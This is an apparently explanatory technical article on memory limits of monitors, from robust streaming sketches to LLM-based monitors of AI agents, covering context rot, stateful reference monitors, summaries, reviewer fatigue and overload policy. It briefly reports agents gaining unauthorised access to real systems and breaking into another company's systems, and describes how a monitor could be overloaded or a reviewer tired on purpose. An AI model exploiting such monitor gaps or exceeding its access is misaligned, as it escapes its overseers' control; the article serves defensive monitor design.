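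*F*₂ can grow larger than the number of events. A billion packets from a single source give an *F*₂ of 10¹⁸, about 60 doublings. Sixty copies with 200 counters each take 96 KB. Keeping them accurate at every moment of the stream takes somewhat more, but still very little memory.

Processing time may be the bigger problem. Each packet would change 12,000 counters, which at Munich's average of 44,000 packets a second means 528 million additions a second. Sketches that change only a few counters per packet need far fewer additions. The theorems cover only memory, so a designer has to check separately that the repair does not slow the monitor until its queue overflows.

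A single sketch can also work. If the monitor publishes a growing total only when it doubles, the number of possible output sequences is limited, and the designer can make the sketch so reliable that it would probably be right in all of them. With a billion events and 30 changes, there are about 2⁷⁸⁹ possible sequences, so the chance of failure on each has to be extremely small. By a rough calculation, this takes about 120 times the memory of a sketch with a 1% chance of failure, compared with 30 times for switching. Woodruff and Zhou recommend the single sketch mainly where the designer wants an extremely small chance of failure anyway.

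### Hiding the random choices

*Differential privacy* is a standard for publishing statistics about people without revealing much about any one of them. Let *D* and *D*′ be two data sets that differ in one person's record. A randomised method *A* meets the standard if, for every set *R* of possible results,

P[*A*(*D*) ∈ *R*] ≤ *e*^*α* · P[*A*(*D*′) ∈ *R*] + *β*,

where *α* and *β* are small. The published result is then almost as likely with one person's record as with another's in its place.

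Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues applied differential privacy to sketches. Their monitor runs many copies of a sketch at once and treats each copy's random choices as one person's private record. It publishes a slightly randomised median of the copies' estimates, and repeats that number until a randomised count indicates that about half the estimates are no longer close to it. The output barely depends on any single copy, so adversaries learn little about the random choices, however they use the output.

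The monitor can then reuse the copies instead of retiring them. If the published number has to change *λ* times, the number of copies grows roughly with the square root of *λ*, which is 1,000 for a million changes. The full formula also contains logarithmic factors and a sizeable constant, so switching needs fewer copies for 30 changes, but reuse becomes attractive when the published number changes very often.

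*Difference estimators*, which Woodruff and Zhou developed in earlier work, save memory in another way. After publishing an accurate estimate, the monitor only has to estimate how much the total has grown since. If the total has grown by a tenth, a 10% error in the growth is only about a 1% error in the total. The monitor can therefore use coarse sketches, which take little memory, for most of its estimates.

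The table compares the published bounds for estimating *F*₂ when items can only be added. The last column shows the factor due to the accuracy term alone, for an error of 1%.

| Method | Memory grows with | Relative to an ordinary sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sketch, fixed input only | 1/*ε*² | 1 |
| Sketch switching | 1/*ε*³ | 100 |
| Differential privacy | 1/*ε*^2.5 | 10 |
| Difference estimators | 1/*ε*² | about 1 |

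The comparison omits factors that depend on *n*, the number of possible items. In the bound for differential privacy, one of these is the fourth power of log *n*, which is about 160,000 for a million items. The ranking could therefore be quite different in a real monitor, and finding out would require building and measuring one.

### How much memory robustness needs

The next table gives the memory needed to estimate *F*₂ to within a small constant factor when there are *n* possible items and the stream's length is at most some power of *n*. "Logarithmic" means a power of log *n*, possibly a high one.

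| | Items can only be added | Items can also be removed |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed input | logarithmic | logarithmic |
| Adaptive input | logarithmic | about *n* for linear sketches; logarithmic for a non-linear method from 2026 |
| Visible state | about *n* | about *n* |

When items can only be added, robust algorithms exist for many of the quantities that monitors use, including the number of different items, the identity of the most frequent ones, and entropy, a measure of how evenly the traffic is spread. These algorithms need more memory than ordinary ones only by logarithmic factors and, for some methods, a factor that depends moderately on accuracy.

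This does not extend to every problem. Chakrabarti, Ghosh and Stoeckl studied algorithms that read a stream of links between *n* points and colour the points so that linked points always have different colours. If no point has more than Δ links, an ordinary algorithm can do this with Δ + 1 colours and memory close to proportional to *n*. A robust algorithm with that much memory may need on the order of Δ² colours. To use only Δ + 1, it needs memory proportional to *n*Δ, about as much as storing all the links.

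Colouring isn't a typical task for a monitor, but the reason for the gap is relevant. A colouring is a long answer that reveals far more than a single rounded number, because any two points with the same colour must be unlinked. Over many rounds, the colourings would have to reveal more correct information than a small memory can hold.

#### When items can also be removed

The repairs above lose their main advantage when items can be removed. If a monitor tracks open connections and a user repeatedly opens and closes the same one, the count alternates between 0 and 1, and any estimate with a limited relative error has to change each time. Sketch switching would need a new copy for every change, possibly one for every event.

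Linear sketches handle removals well when the input is fixed. Hardt and Woodruff showed in 2013 that no choice of weights lets a small linear sketch withstand adaptive input, but their proof covered only streams whose counts could be arbitrary real numbers, and streams in practice consist of whole numbers. *Lifting Linear Sketches* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2025) extended the result to whole numbers. It proved that when items can be added and removed, no small linear sketch with whole-number weights of moderate size is robust for estimating any of a family of measures that includes the square root of *F*₂. To stay within even a constant factor, the number of counters has to grow in proportion to *n*, which saves almost no memory over exact counting.

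A linear sketch makes all its random choices at the start and is deterministic afterwards, so an adversary with enough rounds can gradually find out what the choices were. The theorem applies only to long streams. For shorter streams, robust methods already existed whose memory grows more slowly than the stream. The method based on differential privacy needs memory proportional to about √*m* for *m* events, and a later method reduced this to *m*^0.4 for *F*₂. For a billion events, these come to about 32,000 and 4,000, before other factors.

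In the later method, if few items have a nonzero count, the monitor stores them exactly. If many do, *F*₂ is large, and it takes many single additions and removals to change it noticeably, so the published number can stay the same for longer.

Many researchers had conjectured that when a stream includes removals, every robust method, linear or not, needs memory proportional to *n*. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) disproved this with an algorithm for *F*₂ that needs only logarithmic memory. The algorithm starts new sketches, with new random choices, while the stream is running.

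A new sketch has no information about what came before it, which seems to make it useless for the total. Let *z* be the list of counts from the old part of the stream and *q* the changes since. If ‖*z*‖² stands for the sum of squares of the entries in *z*, then

‖*z* + *q*‖² = ‖*z*‖² + ‖*q*‖² + 2⟨*z*, *q*⟩,

where ⟨*z*, *q*⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The old sketch gives the first term and the new one the second. The third term is small unless the recent changes resemble the old counts. The algorithm deals with these two cases as follows:

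1. It adds the estimates for the old and new parts.
2. It checks the sum against a sketch that has been running since the beginning.
3. If the sum is accurate enough, it publishes the sum.
4. If not, the recent changes must resemble the old counts, which is useful information about *z*. The algorithm publishes the older sketch's estimate and improves a running guess of *z*, which it uses in later estimates.

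Each correction reduces the error in the guess by a fixed proportion, so the number of corrections is at most proportional to (log *n*)/*ε*², with a further logarithmic factor in the full algorithm. The old sketch's random choices affect the output only in those few rounds, and a sketch is easy to protect for a few rounds. The algorithm applies the same idea repeatedly to shorter and shorter parts of the stream.

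This is a major theoretical advance, but it is impractical for a monitor as it stands. According to Woodruff and Zhou's analysis, the memory grows with the eleventh power of log *n*. For a million items, log *n* to base two is about 20, and 20¹¹ bits are about 26 terabytes, even with the hidden constants set to one. By comparison, a million exact counters of eight bytes each take 8 MB. A variant that uses differential privacy reduces the power to about 9.5, which still gives almost 300 GB. The theorem rules out a fundamental obstacle, so it is reasonable to look for simpler methods that need much less memory.

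In July 2026, the same team extended the result to entropy and the number of different items. *Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the number of different items as accurately as desired, again in logarithmic memory and with removals. For long streams with removals, the robust methods known before then that needed less memory than exact counting could estimate this number only to within a constant factor. Both quantities are more common in network monitoring than *F*₂. For example, a sudden rise in the number of addresses that one computer contacts is a typical sign of scanning.

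They also prove a loose equivalence for norms, a broad class of measures. A norm has a small robust algorithm if and only if it has a small ordinary linear sketch. The robust algorithm may be much less accurate, and the theorem assumes it receives some helpful information in advance that depends on the norm. Designers can use the result mainly to decide which quantities are worth attempting.

#### When the adversary can read the memory

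If the adversary can see the monitor's whole state, random choices lose most of their value, because the adversary sees each one before choosing the next event. Woodruff and Zhou prove a formal version of this by comparing a monitor with two people who each hold a list of *n* bits and must find out whether the lists are identical or differ in at least a tenth of their places. The two need to exchange only a few bits if they can make random choices, but a number proportional to *n* if they can't.

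A small summary that stayed accurate while its state was visible would give a short deterministic method, which is impossible. Estimating *F*₂ or the number of distinct items with a visible state therefore takes memory proportional to *n*, even if items can only be added. The original proof covered estimates within one particular constant factor, and Woodruff and Zhou report a later proof for any constant factor.

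The theorem excludes the plain total. If items can only be added, one ordinary counter gives the total exactly and uses no randomness that could leak. Random sampling is another exception, because its guarantee above holds even though the adversary sees the sample.

If *k* random bits stay hidden, the proven lower bound on memory falls to an amount proportional to *n*/2^*k*. For a billion items, 30 hidden bits make this bound trivial. This does not prove that a small-memory algorithm with 30 hidden bits exists, but it suggests that keeping even a small key secret helps a lot.

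Cryptography offers some help when nothing is secret. Ajtai, Braverman and colleagues divide the items into blocks and keep a small sketch of each one. The weights are chosen so that making a non-empty block look empty would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. The monitor counts the non-empty blocks, so with a million items in blocks of 1,000, the result can be too low by a factor of up to 1,000. This is enough to distinguish a handful of contacts from hundreds of thousands, but not to make much finer distinctions.

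#### Adversaries with little memory

In the adaptive setting, the monitor has very little memory, while the adversary remembers every event and output. In *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025) study an adversary that sees only the latest output and can carry at most *k* bits from one round to the next.

The easiest case is an adversary that has no memory and makes no random choices, so it always responds to the same output with the same event. If the monitor rounds its estimates to about 30 possible values, the stream contains at most about 30 different events, and the monitor can count each one exactly. An adversary with *k* bits of memory can respond in up to 2^*k* times as many ways, so the monitor's memory has to grow by a factor of 2^*k*.

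If the adversary also makes random choices, the stream can contain many more items. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues deal with this by treating the stream as a mixture of about 30 × 2^*k* streams written in advance, one for each combination of output and adversary memory. The adversary's responses determine only how much of each stream has appeared so far. For quantities that do not depend on the order of events, this leaves few enough possibilities that making an ordinary sketch more reliable can protect the monitor. The method allows items to be removed as well as added.

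The factor 2^*k* soon becomes too large to be practical: it is about 1,000 for 10 bits and over a billion for 30. The assumption is hard to justify when the adversary is a person, because an intruder can log everything the monitor does. It fits accidental feedback better, such as a program that slows down or retries depending on the latest response. In theory, the 2026 algorithms make the assumption unnecessary for *F*₂ and the number of different items, but Ben-Eliezer and colleagues' method is much simpler.

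### Choosing what to count and what to reveal

A designer does best to choose quantities that can only grow. This advantage has been proved for *F*₂, the number of different items and the other quantities with robust algorithms. For example, a monitor might count the different addresses a computer has contacted today, instead of those it is currently connected to, and start again each day with new random choices. The proof then covers each day separately, as long as the designer chose the daily schedule beforehand. The daily count may be worse at revealing intruders, however, because one who works slowly may stay below the threshold every day.

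Splitting a quantity with removals into two that only grow doesn't always work. For example, the number of open connections is the number opened minus the number closed. If a million have opened and 999,000 have closed, then 1,000 are open, but if the monitor estimates each total to within 1%, the error in the difference can be almost 20,000. For a simple total like this, two exact counters use less memory anyway.

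The theorems also support revealing fewer outputs. Sketch switching needs a copy of the sketch for each change in the published number, so coarser rounding saves memory. With differential privacy, the number of copies grows with the square root of the number of changes. It seems safe to infer that the same applies to alerts, blocks and rate limits, since the proofs don't depend on the form of the output, but the designer has to count every reaction that outsiders can observe, including delays. Operators can still see precise estimates on their own screens, as long as their responses don't reveal those estimates.

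Rounding can delay detection, since a monitor that publishes a new number only when the total doubles may react late to a moderate increase. Rounding the monitor's records would also hide such increases from investigators, who may need the records later. The records can contain exact figures if outsiders cannot read them.

The case for refreshing randomness is more mixed. Sketch switching and the 2026 algorithms rely on fresh random choices and have proven guarantees, but the general advice to change a sketch's seed periodically is only an inference from them. Simply changing the seed loses the history, as a restart does, because the old counters are useless with new signs and the monitor has already discarded the events it would need to recalculate them. A safer arrangement is to start the new sketch early and run it alongside the old one until the new one covers the period of interest.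 This suits rules with a time limit, but uses twice the memory during the overlap.

Facts that decide a verdict on their own still need exact storage, with memory reserved for them. An error of 10% in a traffic estimate is usually harmless, but one wrong bit in "file read" lets the confidential file out. Approximate summaries are better suited to the large volume of less important history. The guarantees here apply only to summaries with a defined error, which excludes the written summaries that language models make.

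## Monitors of AI agents and the limits of their memory

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act, such as by running commands, editing files or sending messages. Each tool call is an event that a monitor can check. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically use a second model as the monitor, to review the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) call such monitors the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies.

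In the confidential-file example, an agent might read the file in its tenth tool call and send it out in its thousandth, so the monitor needs a record of the tenth call. Four kinds of memory can hold that record, and a deployment can combine them.

| Memory | What fills it | What the monitor loses when it is full |
|---|---|---|
| Context window of a model that reads transcripts | the agent's messages, tool calls and their results | whatever the designer leaves out; accuracy may fall much earlier |
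| Policy facts updated at each tool call | new files and messages, and the links between them | speed, and the ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones |
| Written summary | every new batch of events | details that seemed unimportant at the time |
| Attention of human reviewers | approval requests and the material behind them | careful judgement, often with no sign that it has gone |

### Transcripts that do not fit

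The simplest monitor prompts a language model to check the transcript, a log of the agent's messages, tool calls and results, for anything that breaks the rules. The transcript has to fit in the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Developers measure this in tokens, which are short words or parts of words.

Some sessions are far too long for a monitor's context window. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. A window of one million tokens would hold less than a tenth of that, so the designer has to leave something out. Cutting the oldest part may remove the read of the confidential file before the send happens. Reviewing the transcript in separate pieces has the same weakness as searching packets one at a time, because the read may be in one piece and the send in another.

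Processing time can also run out. Suppose each tool call adds 500 tokens, and the monitor rereads the whole transcript at every call. After 1,000 calls the transcript contains 500,000 tokens, but the monitor has read about 250 million. The work grows quadratically, as in Suricata's recent flaws. Storing intermediate results for text that has not changed avoids much of the repeated work.

### Accuracy before the window is full

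A language model can also overlook things in a transcript that fits in its context window. In *Context Rot*, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found that models did worse as their input grew, even on deliberately simple tasks, and that the decline was uneven. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) reports that long contexts led models to give premature and uncertain answers in search tasks, and that managing what stays in the context helped. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) found that frontier models used as monitors miss dangerous actions more often in longer transcripts, and that better prompting partly helps.

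The effect varies a great deal between models. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) tested it on monitors that had to decide whether a service had shown one customer's data to another. Each monitor received two runs of the same session that differed only in the other customers' data, and was told to block the session if the value shown to the customer changed. With this help, accuracy averaged 90% on single exchanges and 86% on 16-turn sessions.

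Xu then varied the session length from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the seven models were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones, losing up to 39 percentage points. The other five stayed level or improved by up to 9 points. The average declined smoothly, although no individual model did, and results on short sessions did not predict which models would fail on long ones.

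The sessions were synthetic, and the models are older than those leading developers use now, so the proportion of two in seven means little for current monitors. Still, sixty-four short turns probably come nowhere near filling a context window, so the size of the window seems a poor guide to how much a monitor can reliably use.

#### When the evidence is not in the transcript

More memory helps only if the transcript contains evidence of the violation. Xu expresses this as a limit on balanced accuracy, the average of the share of violations that a monitor blocks and the share of clean sessions that it approves:

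balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(*P*₀, *P*₁).

*P*₀ and *P*₁ are the probability distributions of transcripts from clean and violating sessions. The total variation distance (TV) measures how much they differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a service shows a customer somebody else's address, and that address is as plausible as the right one, TV is 0 and no monitor that reads only this transcript can do better than guess. In Xu's tests, monitors with a single transcript stayed at about 50% at every length.

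At the other extreme, the service gave a value of the wrong type, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address. A 20-line program caught every case, but nine language models averaged 60.9%, mostly because they didn't know what to check. When Xu told seven of the models to check whether the value had the right type, their average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%.

In a related test, Xu gave six models the customer's correct value from storage. They averaged 68.2% with the value alone, and made no mistakes when they also had a rule to compare it with the value shown. When a designer can state a policy exactly, storing the relevant fact and comparing against it therefore looks more reliable than relying on a model to find the fact in a long transcript. Xu also cites work by Hills and colleagues in which a monitor that tracked links between code changes outperformed monitors that only received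 more history.

### A monitor that stores facts

A *reference monitor* intercepts each action a program attempts and checks it before it happens. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) describes a stateful version for agents. Let *s* be the current state and *t* the tool call that the agent proposes.

1. The monitor intercepts *t* before the tool runs.
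2. It calculates the state that would follow, *s*′ = Δ(*s*, *t*), where Δ is a function that describes what each tool does.
3. It applies the policy to *s*′, which gives either "allow" or "block".
4. If the answer is "allow", the tool runs and *s*′ becomes the current state. If it is "block", the monitor discards *s*′, keeps *s*, and returns an explanation so that the agent can try something else.

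The agent has to wait for the verdict, and this built-in back-pressure prevents a single agent from making calls faster than its monitor can check them. Under the fourth step, a blocked call leaves the state unchanged, so a policy that depends on how often an agent has tried something forbidden needs a separate record of those attempts.

Schneider's security automaton works in much the same way, but its facts are certain. An agent's monitor often has to rely on software that guesses whether a file contains personal data. The monitor designed by Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore stores probabilities, and blocks an action if the probability of a violation could be too high.

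In the main example, a detector gives file *a* a 90% probability of being sensitive and file *b* a 20% probability. The agent runs *a* through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time. The agent then combines the result with *b*, copies the combined file and tries to send the copy to an outside company. The copy is sensitive if *b* is, or if *a* is and the redaction failed.

If these events were independent, the probability that redaction left sensitive data from *a* would be 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The probability for the copy would then be

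0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272.

But the tool may fail on the kind of data that *a* contains. In the worst case, the redacted file is sensitive with probability 0.1 and never at the same time as *b*, so the total probability is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A policy that blocks at 30% or more would stop the send only if the monitor uses the worst-case calculation.

#### How the state grows

This monitor's state grows as the session continues. Every command adds rules, and usually facts, to a graph that records how each file's sensitivity depends on that of earlier files. The example already has six facts: two about the original files, one about the redaction tool and three about the files that the agent created.

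Storing a single probability for each file would save memory but lose information about where the risk came from. Suppose the agent now combines the copy with *b* again. This adds no new data, so the worst case is still 0.3. A monitor that had stored only "at most 0.3" for the copy would have to add *b*'s 0.2 to get 0.5, and would then block some harmless actions.

A fixed set of facts, such as Schneider's one bit for "file read", never fills up, but it doesn't distinguish between files. Tether uses labels to distinguish them, so the number of labels grows with the number of files.

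The exact worst-case calculation must consider every combination of true and false facts. The example has 2⁶, or 64, combinations, but a long session would have far too many. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace this calculation with an approximation that tracks the facts only singly and in pairs. For *n* facts, it needs a matrix with (*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/2 different entries, or 28 in the example. For 1,000 facts, it needs 501,501 entries, which take up only about 4 MB at eight bytes each. They prove that the approximation never gives a lower risk than the exact calculation, so it blocks everything the exact calculation would block, and possibly more.

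A verifier is therefore likely to run out of time before it runs out of memory. The calculation took an average of 221 and 303 milliseconds on two collections of agent sessions, and almost two seconds on more complicated graphs from another kind of security analysis. The team limited each calculation to 15 seconds, after which a verifier uses a looser estimate if it has one. Their method never reached the limit, but an earlier one sometimes did and then blocked more than necessary.

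On the agent sessions, the new method blocked everything that the exact calculation would have blocked, and at least 98% of its blocks were correct by the same standard. The sessions were short because the team excluded any with more than 12 input facts and rules, for which the exact calculation would have taken too long. The team also generated the probabilities at random, so the results measure how closely the method approximates the exact calculation, not how well it detects real leaks. The results also do not show how the monitor would perform in a session of thousands of calls.

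#### What happens in a long session

The limitations that Solko-Breslin and colleagues list suggest that their method copes poorly when an agent merges many files. The worst-case risk rises towards 100% as the agent adds files, even if each one is almost certainly harmless. If every file has a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 50% for a document that draws on 50 files and 100% for one that draws on 100. If the files were independent, the risk for 100 files would be about 63%. The team regards this rise in the worst-case risk as inherent in any method that makes no assumptions about how the risks are related. Information about those relationships can tighten the estimate.

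When this happens, the monitor fails closed. Unlike a monitor with a full packet buffer, it still catches the confidential file, but it can no longer distinguish that file from a harmless one. Operators may then be tempted to raise the threshold or switch the monitor off. The paper mentions asking the user for approval when the calculation gets too large, but warns that this could cause approval fatigue.

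The monitor's state can also be wrong when plenty of memory is free. The monitor needs a description of what every tool does to data, but agents often write and run their own scripts, which nobody can describe in advance. Solko-Breslin and colleagues leave automatic descriptions of new scripts to future work.

### Summaries of summaries

A written summary can cover behaviour that nobody has written a rule for. One common form is a *running summary*, in which a model repeatedly condenses the previous summary and the latest events into a new one. Once a version omits a detail, later versions cannot recover it. If each rewrite had a 99% chance of keeping the fact that the agent read the confidential file, only about 37% of summaries would still contain it after 100 rewrites.

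Summarising in layers reduces the number of rewrites. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI company Anthropic used this method to review what customers did with a model that can operate a computer, looking for harm that becomes apparent only across many interactions. For example, a single request to click a button gives little indication of whether it is part of a website test or a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks.

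The system has two levels of summary, followed by a classification.

| Level | What it takes in | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction summary | one prompt and response, up to hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images | a few hundred tokens on the user's intent, real-world outcomes and details such as language | the images and nearly all the wording |
| Usage summary | hundreds of interaction summaries, usually from one user | types of use, possible harms, and citations to representative interactions | most of what was particular to each interaction |
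| Harm classification | a summary | one of several harm tiers | the reasons, which remain in the summary |

If a 200,000-token interaction is reduced to a 300-token summary, 300 such summaries take up 90,000 tokens and represent as many as 60 million. Unlike a sketch, the summaries have no defined error, but they cite the originals, so a reviewer can recover lost detail as long as the company keeps those originals and somebody has a reason to look.

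Staff compared interaction summaries with the original material, which included deliberate tests and real use. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough to determine harm and 98% complete enough. At that rate of completeness, about six summaries would lack something important for a user with 300 interactions. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 294, but the loss of one confidential file might be missed because it could depend on a single interaction.

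Human reviewers first read the usage summary. If they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The sample matters because the citations cover only interactions that the summarising model selected as relevant. As described, though, reviewers drew the sample only after a summary had raised concern. They would probably never see a harmful interaction that was not reflected in its summary, unless something else about the same user raised concern.

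The method found harms its instructions had not listed, including attempts to buy ingredients for explosives. Sumers and colleagues report that usage summaries were highly reliable in practice, but that the summaries' quality is harder to measure because they contain more abstract conclusions. They present the work as early research.

### Human reviewers

Summaries and approval requests eventually reach people, whose attention is also limited. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes how a reviewer has to keep the agent's goals, plan, earlier actions and current state in mind at every decision, while new material arrives faster than anyone can read it. Reviewers are often users with their own work to finish. After approving many requests, they stop paying close attention, which researchers call *approval fatigue*.

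Mitchell and colleagues argue that reviewing agents' work also reduces a reviewer's capacity to do it. They draw on the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which the more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Experienced developers start to use shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Unlike a packet buffer's capacity, a reviewer's may shrink over months of use. If developers train later models on people's approvals, careless approvals could also make those models worse.

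This position paper relies heavily on research into other kinds of automation, and there is still little direct evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most earlier work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or based on artificial tasks, and says that research on how people oversee AI in practice is only beginning.

#### Fewer requests, better review

If reviewers tire, sending them more requests can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with 125 actions by coding agents, many of them deliberately hard to judge. A program gives every action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a reviewer. The reviewer's reliability after *ℓ* reviews is

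*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do without tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half of them at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if everything goes to the reviewer |
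|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan says that this pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and is not a finding about real people. The formula also leaves out recovery after a break and assumes a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes. Still, some fatigue of this kind is very plausible, so an assessor should ask how many requests each reviewer handles, as well as which actions require approval. The simulation also suggests that someone could tire a reviewer on purpose, and that sending fewer routine actions for approval makes this harder.

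Measuring how much a reviewer has lost would be difficult, because people may disagree about the right answer. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. They agreed only moderately. The most relaxed reviewer rated 87 actions as safe, while the most cautious rated 45 as safe.

### How far the comparison with networks holds

The queue arithmetic is much the same for agents. Suppose 20 agents each ask for approval six times an hour, and a proper review takes one minute. A single reviewer would receive two hours of work every hour, so half the requests would go unreviewed no matter how many the queue could hold.

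When many agents share one monitoring model, a busy agent can delay the verdicts on a quiet one, so isolating sources from each other matters here as it does in audit systems.

Overload is harder to recognise in monitors of AI agents than in network monitors. Bro could count the packets it had dropped, and a full buffer is easy to detect. A language model's verdict has the same form whether it considered an early event or overlooked it, and a tired reviewer's approval looks like any other in the log. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *oversight saturation* for agents acting faster than people can review them, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything fails.

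Packet buffers also have a known capacity, so Dharmapurikar and Paxson could calculate how many hostile hosts their device would withstand before it lost any legitimate data. No comparable formula gives the length at which a language model becomes unreliable. Xu's results suggest that assessors have to measure this length for each model, using the lengths that occur in practice, and repeat the test when the model changes.

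Isolation is also harder to guarantee when a model summarises transcripts for the monitor, because the model reads text written by the agent or by strangers, and its summary becomes part of the monitor's state. An outsider can fill a network monitor's lookup table but cannot normally write arbitrary text into its verdict. Sumers and colleagues kept their exact instructions to the summarising model private to reduce the risk of attacks on it. This is a reasonable extra precaution, but it seems safer to base a design on Paxson's assumption that attackers eventually learn how a monitor works.

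### The outlook for readable evidence

All four kinds of memory depend on events that the monitor can interpret, and such events may become less common. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 experts for *Loss of Oversight*, a UK AI Security Institute report published in May, and identified more than twenty ways oversight could deteriorate. Today's agents store their memories and communicate with each other in text. Future agents might store memories as lists of numbers that people cannot read, or keep changing their own internal parameters between sessions. Unlimited memory would then let a monitor keep a complete record, but the monitor could not interpret it.

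Monitors could still see actions. Taylor and colleagues call monitoring actions alone a floor for oversight. They say it works where harmful actions are obviously incriminating but is not sufficient. The experts disagreed about how far such monitoring could prevent harm, and about whether models that reason without readable text will replace current ones.

UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that existing oversight techniques largely work well for now, but that some loss of oversight could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of the properties it depends on. The institute has since tracked these properties in its own tests of new models. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of them were weakening, some faster than expected.

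### The public record

There appears to be no published case of an AI agent deliberately exhausting a monitor's memory. Several accounts of this year's incidents describe other failures. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) covers three cases in which models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems after a configuration error gave them internet access. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes agents that acted against real people during a security test, and reports that the institute has since introduced real-time monitoring. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its monitor of agents' written reasoning was not running when its agents broke into another company's systems in July.

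These incidents reveal little about how monitors hold up under load, because the monitors were switched off. Other cases may have gone unreported or unrecognised, particularly if the only symptom was a missed action in a very long transcript. The argument for designing against exhaustion therefore rests on tests, simulations and experience with network and audit monitors.

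## What a monitor should do when it is overloaded

Every monitor described so far reaches a load at which it can no longer check everything. Its behaviour then depends on its settings, or on the program's defaults if the designer never considered the question. It is better to choose that behaviour beforehand, because nobody has time to weigh the trade-offs during an overload.

### What each response costs

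A monitor that can delay a program's actions has three basic options: fail open and let unchecked actions proceed, fail closed and refuse them, or slow the source with back-pressure. The table uses the rates from the earlier queue example. The buffer is already full, and for one minute programs attempt 300,000 actions a second while the monitor can check 200,000.

| Response | Unchecked actions | Refused actions | Time to finish the minute's work |
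|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 6 million | none | 60 seconds |
| Fail closed | none | 6 million | 60 seconds, with a third of the work undone |
| Back-pressure | none | none | 90 seconds |

Back-pressure looks best here because it adds only half a minute of delay, but it works only if the source can wait and the overload ends. If customers keep sending requests to a web server at the higher rate, the server falls another 30 seconds behind every minute. A designer who chooses back-pressure must therefore set a maximum acceptable delay and decide what happens when it is exceeded.

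Linux Audit has a setting for each of these decisions. When its backlog is full, the kernel waits up to a set time for room and then acts according to a failure flag. The manual page *auditctl(8)* lists three values for the flag: do nothing, write a message to the system log (the default), or panic, which halts the machine. It advises that secure environments will probably want to use panic. According to *audit_set_failure(3)*, a panic is meant to prevent further use of the machine.

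The choice between failing open and failing closed depends on the likely harm. Let *p* be the probability that an unchecked action is harmful, *H* the cost of that harm, and *S* the cost of refusing a legitimate action. Failing closed is cheaper on average if

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*S*.

If a leak does 100,000 times as much harm as a refused request, failing closed is worthwhile once about one unchecked action in 100,000 is harmful. Nobody knows these numbers precisely, but the fraction of harmful actions is probably higher during an overload than at other times, because an intruder may have caused the overload. The right choice also depends on the action. A monitor could let an agent read public documentation unchecked while still holding every attempt to send data out.

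Falco, an open-source tool that checks system calls against rules, can observe these calls but not block them, so it always fails open. It can respond to a dropped event by ignoring it, logging it, raising an alert or exiting, according to Falco's *Actions For Dropped System Call Events*. Exiting stops Falco but not the machine, so programs run unmonitored until Falco restarts, whereas a panic in Linux Audit stops the whole machine.

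### Confining a halt to its cause

The main objection to failing closed is that anyone who can overload the monitor can stop everyone's work. Linux Audit has one backlog for the whole machine, so with the panic setting, a single program that generates too many events could bring down all the others. In a hospital, such an outage might well do more damage than most break-ins.

Official guidance leaves the decision to each organisation. The US government's security control for audit logging failures, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to named staff within a set time, followed by whatever further action the organisation has chosen, such as overwriting the oldest records or shutting the system down. An older wording on STIG Viewer adds that organisations may choose different actions depending on the type, location and severity of the failure.

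However, a monitor can confine the halt to the party that caused it. When Suricata is set up to block traffic, it fails closed by default in most of the situations described in its *Exception Policies*, including full memory. Where possible, it drops only the affected connection and lets others continue. Similarly, NoDrop, the audit system that makes each thread process its own records, pauses only the thread whose buffer is full.

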